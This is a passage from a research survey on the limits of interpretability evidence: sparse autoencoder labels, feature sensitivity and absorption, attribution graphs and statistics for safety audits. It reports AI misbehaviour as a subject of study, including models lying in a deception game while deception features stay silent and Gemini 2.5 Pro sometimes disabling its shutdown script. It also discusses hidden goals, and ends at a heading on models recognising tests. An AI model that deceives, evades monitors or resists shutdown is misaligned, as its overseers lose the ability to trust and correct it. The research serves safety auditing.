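To label a feature, a researcher runs the model over a large collection of texts, sorts the passages by how strongly the feature fires, and looks for what the top ones have in common. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages for each feature they discuss. For one feature, all the examples shown mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

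Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to read. Language models therefore write most labels and usually check them too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical check in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One copy of GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages on which the feature fires most strongly and writes a label. Another copy reads the label and 100 passages, half of which make the feature fire, and guesses whether each passage does. The label's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

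A low score can be due to a problem with the feature or with its label. Suppose a feature fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A label about friendship and letters would score badly, although the feature is a good detector of spelling mistakes. A feature that fires on passages with nothing in common would score badly under any label. Kim and colleagues built a tool that helps people tell these cases apart. It has several models label each feature independently and treats agreement as a sign that the label is reliable, though the models could share a bias.

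### Four claims behind one label

When a researcher reports that a "deception" feature fired, a reader could take any of four claims from it.

| Claim | What it is about | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits the strongest firings | The top passages | Reading those passages |
| The label fits all firings | Every token on which the feature fires | A random sample of firings, including weak ones |
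| The feature fires whenever the concept is present | Every text that contains the concept | Texts with the concept, found without using the feature |
| The feature changed this output | One output | Removing the feature on this input and running the model again |

Researchers can test arithmetic features on every case, which shows how far a label can be from a feature's full behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given features from example passages alone. They had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, because of the text that followed the places where it fired in the examples. It fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so it would not fire on 7 + 8. They expect labels to be worse for features such as those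 involved in refusals, where nobody can list every case.

Label scores cover some weaker firings, because the test passages make the feature fire at varying strengths. But they are poor evidence that a feature fires whenever its concept is present. The test passages on which the feature does not fire are chosen at random, and few random passages contain any particular concept. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the passages on which a "maths" feature does not fire are maths passages. A test with 50 non-firing passages would include at least one of these misses only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

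None of this shows that the feature affected an output. To test that, a researcher subtracts only the feature's contribution, fᵢ(x)dᵢ, from the activation on that input and lets the model continue. The effect can be small, as it was for many of the features that mattered to Tiwari and colleagues' true/false probe. Forcing a feature to fire strongly shows how it can affect the output, but doesn't measure its effect in the original run.

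### Features that miss their own concept

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features fire on new texts that resemble their top passages. They call the share of such texts that make a feature fire its *sensitivity*, and measure it as follows:

1. Collect 15 passages on which the feature fires, ten of them the strongest.
2. Show the passages to a language model and ask for ten new texts with the same property. The prompt leaves out the feature's label, because a vague label leads to texts that miss the point.
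3. Run the model under study on the new texts and count how many make the feature fire.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If every feature fired on 80% of all matching texts, about 44 of the 1,347 would still score half or less in a sample of ten. We would expect fewer than one to score as low as the 23 did, so chance can't explain those.

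A feature might also fail to fire because the generated texts are poor matches for its real passages. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare generated texts with a feature's real passages without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to make the feature fire, the judges rated 79% indistinguishable from the real passages. They gave the same rating to 83% of real passages, so the failures are mostly due to the features, not the texts.

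Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The same trend appeared in seven kinds of sparse autoencoder, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

These averages cover only the features that Tian and colleagues could test. The researchers left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. These criteria excluded 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the largest ones. Features for rare behaviours, which matter most in a safety audit, are the most likely to be missing from the results.

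### Feature absorption

Sparsity can cause a feature not to fire on some examples of its concept. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described *feature absorption*, in which a general feature does not fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a "maths" feature may not fire on algebra.

A small example shows why training favours this. Suppose a model represents every maths text with a direction m and adds a second direction a when the text is about algebra. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. A geometry text then has the activation m, and an algebra text has m + a. Two different dictionaries can rebuild both activations perfectly:

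| Dictionary | Direction of "maths" | Direction of "algebra" | Features that fire on an algebra text | Sparsity term for that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | m | a | Both | λ × 2 |
| Absorbed | m | m + a | "Algebra" only | λ × 1.41 |

The sparsity term is smaller for the absorbed dictionary because one vector of length √2 adds less to it than two vectors of length 1. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the "maths" feature has weights m − a, it fires at strength 1 on geometry and 0 on algebra.

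If 30% of maths texts are about algebra, the absorbed "maths" feature has a sensitivity of 70%. Every text that makes it fire is about maths, so the label looks perfect to anyone who reads only those texts. The model still represents algebra as maths, and so does the dictionary, because the "algebra" direction includes m. Only a researcher who watches the "maths" feature alone will miss this. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same kind of gap in a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

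### Silent features while models lie

How much a silent feature reveals depends on its sensitivity. If a feature fires on a share s of texts with the concept and a share f of texts without it, silence multiplies the odds that the concept is present by

(1 − s) / (1 − f).

Suppose a text has a 10% chance of being deceptive before we look at the feature, and the feature never fires on honest texts. If the feature fires on 90% of deceptive texts (a sensitivity of 0.9), then seeing it not fire lowers that chance to 1.1%. If its sensitivity is 0.2, the chance falls only to 8.2%. For most features on most behaviours, nobody has measured sensitivity, so a reader can't tell which case applies.

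*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with actual lies. It adapts a party game in which the model secretly leads the Fascist party and wins if the other players elect it president. They demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

The researchers then used a public dictionary for Gemma 2 to examine lies. Four features had labels that seemed relevant: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive on most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably.

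They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but none of these changes prevented the lies. Turning down a banana feature with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool itself worked.

One likely explanation is that the labels describe a topic. A feature whose top passages come from spy novels and news about misinformation may detect text *about* deception. A model that writes "I am a Liberal" is deceiving the other players, but the sentence doesn't mention deception. Templeton and colleagues had cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying are different. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test would not reveal this problem either. It generates texts that resemble the top passages, so a feature could score 1.0 on stories about betrayal and never fire when the model lies.

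Despite this result, the models' activations may still contain signs of lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, for example, detected false reports by AI agents. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and most of their models played between 2 and 30 games. They prompted the model to play ruthlessly, so it may have represented the lie as a move in a game.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared all the features at once. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading, and the overall pattern of firing separated responses that carried out the trade from refusals. The features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data", which suggests the dictionary picked up the writing of a trade order more than any dishonesty. The researchers describe the separation as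 a pattern across the population of responses, which is a weaker result than being able to judge a single response.

### Is there one right set of features?

A claim that a model "has a feature for" something assumes that the features belong to the model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries converge on a single, complete set of indivisible features.

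"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trains eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 features. The paper inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the error in the reconstructed activations. If the error falls, the new feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the new feature duplicates it.

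Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". A smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, and a researcher who concludes that the model has no feature for X may only have chosen too small a dictionary.

Larger dictionaries also split and combine the features of smaller ones. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, a single feature for base64, a way of encoding files as text, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. As an example of combination, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with only six features, but a blue square then makes two of them fire. If the dictionary has nine features, one for each pair of colour and shape, only one fires. The sparsity term therefore favours the nine, although they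 contain no new information.

To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. The "Einstein" feature split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

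Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and they advise trying several for each task. They studied only two models and none of the largest dictionaries. Still, a dictionary feature is a unit the researcher has partly chosen, like the states or regions in Robinson's census data, so the number of "deception features" can change with the dictionary even when the model stays the same.

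Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests show that a dictionary has learned anything. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and others very rare, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with exactly the right number of features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones.

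There is no list of true directions to compare with in real language models, so the study used baselines that could learn much less. In the closest baseline, every feature's direction started random and had to stay near its starting point.

| Test | Fully trained | Near-random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
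| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near" here means that the baseline's directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some other, meaningful direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions rarely exceed 0.05. The constraint therefore left the baseline plenty of room to learn.

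Stricter baselines did worse on some tests. With completely fixed random directions, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, although single features identified concepts as well as before. With the encoder's weights frozen at random values instead, chance largely determined which texts made each feature fire, and only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7.

So training accomplishes something, but a high label score is weak evidence that a feature corresponds to part of the model's own calculation. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

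Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a standard for the whole dictionary. Its features should be *atomic interpretable units*: each feature stands for one concept, no two stand for the same concept, every concept has a feature, every feature gets used, and only a few fire on any one input.

Researchers usually assess whether each feature stands for one concept, then average the results over the dictionary, giving every feature equal weight. Zhang and Wang object that some features contribute far more than others. In dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total firing strength on an input.

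They therefore ranked features by their average share of the firing strength and scored the labels separately in each quarter of the ranking. A language model saw a label and three passages and tried to order the passages by firing strength. Random guessing would get the order right 17% of the time. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the model got it right 61.8% of the time for the quarter with the largest share and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was not statistically significant in two of the seven kinds of sparse autoencoder. But because of it, an equal-weight average slightly overstates how well labels score for the features that appear most in explanations.

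The most active features also had more near-duplicates. In one dictionary, a feature that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessives such as "whose" had similar directions. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Adding either direction to the model's activations usually raised the score of the same target word. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. As with absorption, a researcher who tracks only one of the features will miss cases where another fires instead.

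### Attribution graphs: tracing features on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues use dictionary features to trace how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. The resulting diagram is an *attribution graph*. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a *transcoder*, which reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so it can take the MLP's place. The steps are:

1. Replace every MLP in the model with transcoder features. The result is the *replacement model*.
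2. Run the original model on the chosen prompt, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token. These corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*.
3. Hold each attention head's pattern of attention fixed at what it was on this prompt.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each feature on every later one, as the feature's firing strength multiplied by the weight that connects them.
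5. Remove the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

In one example, the model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each of which leads to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position. Those lead to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it affects the output mainly by changing the attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

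Without the corrections in step 2, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but this is no evidence that the graph is right. If an MLP's output is 10 and the features supply 7, the error node supplies the other 3, and it would supply 9 if the features supplied only 1.

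Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one example, the model refused a request for malware in which some words were scrambled. Almost every node on those words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also hold attention fixed, which can leave out how the model chose an answer. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B. The graph linked this choice to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when suppressing one of them produced the answer.

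The arrows also need testing, because the replacement model may compute the same output differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. When they removed a feature from the original model, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects on other features. An arrow is therefore a good hypothesis, which a researcher can test by removing the source feature on that prompt.

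### From one graph to a general mechanism

The method's developers are careful to say that each graph describes a single output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind a particular output. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, who come from five organisations, call them "execution traces" in a joint report. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers.

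A feature may not fire on every prompt that its label seems to cover. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". Several features had seemed to mean "say 'during'", but none fired on all twelve prompts, and features from larger dictionaries tended to fire on fewer. Someone who concluded from one prompt's graph that the model has a general "say 'during'" feature would be wrong about some of the other eleven prompts.

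In the study of addition, the researchers checked the features on all 10,000 sums and found that the pathways in the graph for 36 + 59 were part of a wider pattern. Some features detect the numbers, others act as a lookup table for pairs of final digits, and these lead to features for the sum. This supports a claim about two-digit addition in one prompt format. For most other tasks, the researchers found the connections between features hard to interpret without a particular prompt.

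The joint report suggests merging the graphs from many prompts, but it also warns that transcoders can break up structures in the original model. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, but the graphs show lookup tables instead. So even if the same lookup table appears in a thousand graphs, it could still reflect how the transcoder divides up the calculation.

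A researcher could support a general claim by naming the prompts it covers, counting how many show the pathway, and then removing the pathway from the original model on fresh prompts. Counting requires deciding which features are equivalent, because different features fire on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand. Anyone who does so should settle on the groups before looking at the fresh prompts, because it's easy to widen the groups until a familiar pathway appears.

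### Where incomplete coverage costs less

Lindsey and colleagues argue for dictionaries by comparing them with probes. A researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe for it, but can train a dictionary without choosing any, so the dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. They liken this to the observations of finch beaks that preceded the theory of evolution. Researchers can then use probes and interventions to test the ideas they get from the dictionary.

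Templeton and colleagues found features that fire both on code with security flaws and on general discussion of them. Some features also fire on relevant images, although the dictionary was trained only on text. In a study of why models make things up, Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. This gave them a specific idea to test with pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin. Even the deception study produced a lead, since the "secrecy in interactions" feature fired on the lies and nobody yet knows how it behaves on honest statements.

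Missing features do less harm when a researcher is looking for ideas than when a developer is offering reassurance about safety. Suppose a dictionary has usable features for four of the ten concepts that a model relies on in some task. The researcher gets four ideas and can check each by other means. If a label is wrong, an experiment fails. But if the developer's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, cites features that did not fire as reassurance, the model could still be using the six missing concepts undetected, and studying the four features more carefully would not reveal them.

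## What must be shown before a claim moves to another unit

A measurement on one unit can support a claim about another only with further evidence, and the evidence needed depends on the two units. For example, a developer who cites an inactive dictionary feature as evidence that a model is not misbehaving also needs to know how often the feature fires when the model does misbehave.

| Measured on | Claimed about | Further evidence needed |
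|---|---|---|
| A dataset | One instance | Little spread between instances, or a rerun of that instance with the suspected cause changed |
| A few instances | A dataset | Random selection, and a rate with an interval |
| A dataset | New data | A transfer test |
| One model | Its training method | Several training runs |

### From a dataset to one instance

An average describes every instance well if the instances hardly differ. If an intervention has an average effect of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the share of instances on which it has no effect or the opposite effect is at most

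σ² / (σ² + μ²),

whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose a steering vector adds 1.1 to the logit difference on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it can fail or backfire on at most 0.8% of inputs. In the earlier example with the same average and 30% of inputs reversed, the standard deviation was about 1.4 and the limit is 61%, which rules out very little.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact causal effects of interventions on model components for single inputs and found that these effects varied greatly. They conclude that a component's effect is not a fixed property of the component.

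Even a small spread gives only the odds that a dataset-level claim holds for an instance, and those odds apply only to instances picked in the same way as the rest of the dataset. But people usually ask about a case because something unusual happened in it. In the small loan model with a rare variable, for example, the top-ranked variable was the main one for 99% of applicants but for none of the rejected ones.

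The other option is to rerun the instance with the suspected cause changed. If a safety team thinks a model complied with a harmful request because it was presented as fiction, the team can remove the fictional framing and rerun the request. If the model samples its words at random, the rerun should reuse the original random numbers, which the software can record in advance. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this to generate alternative versions of student writing, changing only the target score in the prompt.

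Reusing the random numbers matters because overall rates don't determine what would have happened in a single case. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, an intervention lowers that to 50%, and the response in question was "yes". If the model samples again with new random numbers, it has a 50% chance of repeating the answer. If it reuses the same random numbers, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* describes, the chance is 83% (0.5/0.6), because the intervention flips only the "yes" answers that were close to being "no". The overall rates are the same with both methods.

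### From a few instances to a dataset

An analyst who wants to generalize from examples has to select them at random, decide beforehand what counts as a positive case, and report the rate with an interval. For a rate p measured on n cases, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that this formula works badly on small samples. If an auditor reads 20 random responses and finds a false statement in 2 of them, the formula gives an interval from −3% to 23%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 3% to 30%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

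The usual formula for a confidence interval works worst when the auditor finds no failures. The interval then has zero width, as if the auditor had proved that the model never fails. A better approach is to find the failure rate above which a sample with no failures would be very unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

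A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million responses. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean trials. The bound also applies only to the kind of use the auditor sampled. An attacker who tries hundreds of wordings until one works is not sampling at random, so 300 clean conversations with ordinary users are weak evidence about that risk.

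### How many independent observations there are

These formulas assume independent cases, but tokens from the same response tend to resemble each other. If n tokens come from responses of m tokens each, and two tokens in the same response have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

A sample of 200 responses of 150 tokens each has 30,000 tokens. If r, the correlation between tokens in the same response, is 0.3, the sample carries as much information as 30,000 / 45.7, or about 660, independent observations. If a probe flags 5% of the tokens, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, rather than the 0.25 calculated by treating every token as independent.

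Longer responses would barely increase the effective sample size. At 300 tokens each, it is still about 660, and it can never exceed 667 (200/0.3). Doubling the number of responses would double it. If the claim is about the share of *responses* that contain a flagged token, there are only 200 observations, however long the responses are.

The denominator in the formula is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys. It can be large in language-model tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports results for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 with the questions treated as independent and 1.34 with them grouped by passage, so the 9,622 questions were equivalent to only about 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, grouping increased the standard error by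 just 10%.

Miller's formula adds up the correlations within each group, so the analyst doesn't have to guess r. The analyst can also resample whole groups many times and see how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this method.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. Suppose an auditor's 300 trials without a failure came from 10 prompts with 30 answers each. In the worst case, where all the answers to a prompt succeed or fail together, only 10 trials are independent, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 26%.

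### From one dataset to new data

Extending a claim to data from another source takes a transfer test, in which the researcher keeps the probe, threshold or steering strength unchanged and measures the result on a random sample of the new data. A larger sample from the original source doesn't show what will happen on the new data. Joshi and colleagues list several kinds of failure that transfer tests have exposed: edited facts revert when someone rewords the prompt, steering vectors have the wrong strength on unfamiliar prompts, and probes stop working when the data change.

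A calculation can sometimes predict the result. Joshi and colleagues recommend the theory of *transportability*, which sets out when a causal effect measured in one population can be applied to another. Suppose a steering vector adds 2 to the logit difference when the intended answer has the label A, and nothing when it has the label B. On test data with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 1. On new data where only 10% of the intended answers have the label A, it should be

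0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2.

This prediction is right only if the effect within each group stays the same, and the researcher still has to check that on at least some of the new data.

A successful transfer to one new dataset supports a claim about that dataset. For a claim about new data in general, each dataset counts as one observation. Natarajan and colleagues' deception probe was nearly perfect on one dataset and worse than guessing on another, so testing it on only one new dataset could have been very misleading.

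### From one model to its training method

A million prompts can measure a model's refusal rate very precisely, but they are all observations of the same model. If the developer repeated the training with different random starting values, the new model might have a different rate. With k training runs and m independent prompts for each model, the variance of the average rate is

τ²/k + s²/(km),

where τ² is the variance between runs and s² is the variance between prompts. Testing more prompts reduces only the second term. With a single run, the researcher can't even estimate τ².

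One trained model is therefore one observation about its training method. If that model has no hidden goal, a zero-failures calculation lets the researcher say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of runs of the method would produce a model with a hidden goal. Five clean models lower the bound to 45%, and ten lower it to 26%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59. These bounds assume that the researcher's test would have found a hidden goal in any model that had one.

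Ordinary significance tests become unreliable when researchers compare only a few models. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time give one 8–12% of the time with 11–20 models. The usual advice is to have about 50 groups, which here means models.

Few developers could afford to train a large model five times, let alone 59. Developers can repeat the training on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones. Saved copies from different stages of one run can't replace separate runs, because they share most of their training history. If only one model exists, researchers can still make well-supported claims about that model.

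### What a rerun of one case leaves open

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about a single prompt "largely unverifiable" without controlled data, though their guide to classifying evidence lists patching for one specific prompt as counterfactual. A narrow claim about one forward pass is easy to verify. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a researcher can replace its layer-5 activation with the one from "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes to "Rome", the researcher knows that this replacement caused the change on this prompt.

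Joshi and colleagues' caution is better justified when researchers draw a broader conclusion, for example, that the model normally uses this activation to choose the city.

**Could the model have reached the altered state?** *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows how easily patching can produce an activation that the model would never produce itself. Suppose all normal activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, including two at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the normal range. In the paper's experiments, three common intervention methods all produced activations that differed from normal ones.

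Such a difference is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. It is a problem if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. Even when such a pathway is activated, it is still true that the replacement makes the model answer "Rome", but it may not be true that the model normally chooses the city this way.

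Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this problem. They added artificial pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but could switch on when an intervention pushed the activations outside their normal range. They could then turn the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

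The distance between a patched activation and normal ones doesn't reliably show whether the patch works through an artificial pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two measures of this distance had AUROCs of 0.21–0.46, worse than guessing, because the interventions that worked through an artificial pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than the other successful ones. The AUROC of a third measure, the Mahalanobis distance, ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across settings. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score responses, uses the Mahalanobis distance to flag suspicious patches, so the absence of a flag doesn't prove that a patch is sound.

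Liu and Chen check a patch by forcing every later neuron they examined back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This worked well when the artificial pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, with AUROCs of 0.82–1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version helped in some of these cases.

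The artificial pathways show that the error is possible but don't show that it is common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task, but only for a method that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The check could also have missed abnormal combinations in all of these models.

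**Did the intervention change only the named concept?** *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* tested this by editing GPT2-XL to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, then regenerating sentences with the random numbers inferred from the originals. In one sentence, the city changed from Paris to Rome, but the founding date also changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. Other sentences changed in ways unrelated to the city, and 45.4% of the new Louvre sentences still placed it in Paris. The edit also changed sentences that the model wrote from unrelated Wikipedia openings, with a typical edit distance of 10–15%.

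Some of these changes may be reasonable consequences of the edit, since a museum in Rome would probably have had a different founder. A researcher therefore has to say what should stay the same before testing whether it did. For "had the model not recognised the request as harmful", that might include the topic, the language and the apparent identity of the user. If harmful requests in the researcher's data are also ruder than harmless ones, a direction that seems to represent harm may partly represent rudeness. To separate the two, the researcher needs polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones.

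### How often claims go further than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues surveyed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They placed each claim and the method behind it on Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial coding under human oversight, using a guide that linked methods and verbs to levels. For example, the guide classed probing as association and the verb "encodes" as a counterfactual claim. The survey recorded a gap when a claim's wording was at a higher level than its method.

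Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, including 23 with a gap of two levels. The 95% interval is about 44–63%, accounting for several claims coming from each paper. If the claims had been independent, it would have been about 46–61%.

The exact figure depends heavily on the coding:

- When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or from "the", as in "the circuit", the rate fell to 47.0%.
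- Claude Opus 4.5 gave a rate of 41.9% when it classified the same claims again with a single fixed prompt.
- Seven language models, including Claude, agreed unanimously on whether there was a gap for only 47.8% of the claims.
- The checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which conflicts with their coding guide. If the 23 two-level gaps didn't count, the rate would be 41%.

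The survey shows that readers could often take a claim to be stronger than its evidence. Joshi and colleagues say this doesn't show the findings are unreliable, since many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information. They also coded hedged claims as unhedged. The survey measured gaps in the type of causal claim, not how often papers confuse a dataset with an instance or a model with its training method.

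Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers had a section stating the assumptions behind their causal claims. A causal claim from patching, for instance, relies on the assumption that the patch doesn't switch on a dormant pathway. None of the 10 papers in their first audit had such a section, although 6 discussed some assumptions. Five of the 10 used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions.

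A second audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but this is very weak evidence because the two coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text. The first audit covered the main text, but Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers by hand and one person coded them. Even if the 10 had been a random sample, up to 26% of papers could have had the section.

Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. They accept that this could become boilerplate, and suggest reviewers look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

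### Is a working method enough?

Some researchers think much of this accounting is unnecessary. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge a method by how well it performs on a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, often judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations, but says it learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected probes built on dictionary features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

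In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that the instructions conflicted, and added an instruction that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, and the team had not needed a circuit, dictionary or theory of counterfactuals to get this result.

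Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced it also holds outside that task. A method can succeed by using a shortcut that is absent from the real problem. Nanda and colleagues accept this danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could differ from the goal, and to test on other data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports their approach, adds that the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal.

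The two sides disagree less than it first seems. A company that filters requests with a probe doesn't need a causal account of the model, as long as it regularly checks the probe's error rates, in the right unit, on a random sample of current requests. But even the shutdown result is a rate, so the number of independent trials limits how confident anyone can be in a claim of "always".

Causal evidence becomes more valuable when nobody can test the real situation in advance because it involves an attack no one has thought of or a model that doesn't exist yet. Joshi and colleagues argue that stating the assumptions behind a method makes its failures predictable. That would be a strong reason to do the extra work, but most of their examples are failures that other researchers had already found by testing.

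## Safety conclusions re-examined at the right unit

Many published safety conclusions that rest on interpretability appear in system cards. Most of the claims below come from Anthropic's cards, which now report on a model's activations as well as its behaviour. A card is first-hand evidence of what the company did and found. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that a card is not independent evidence of how safe one model is compared with another.

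### Does Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognises tests?

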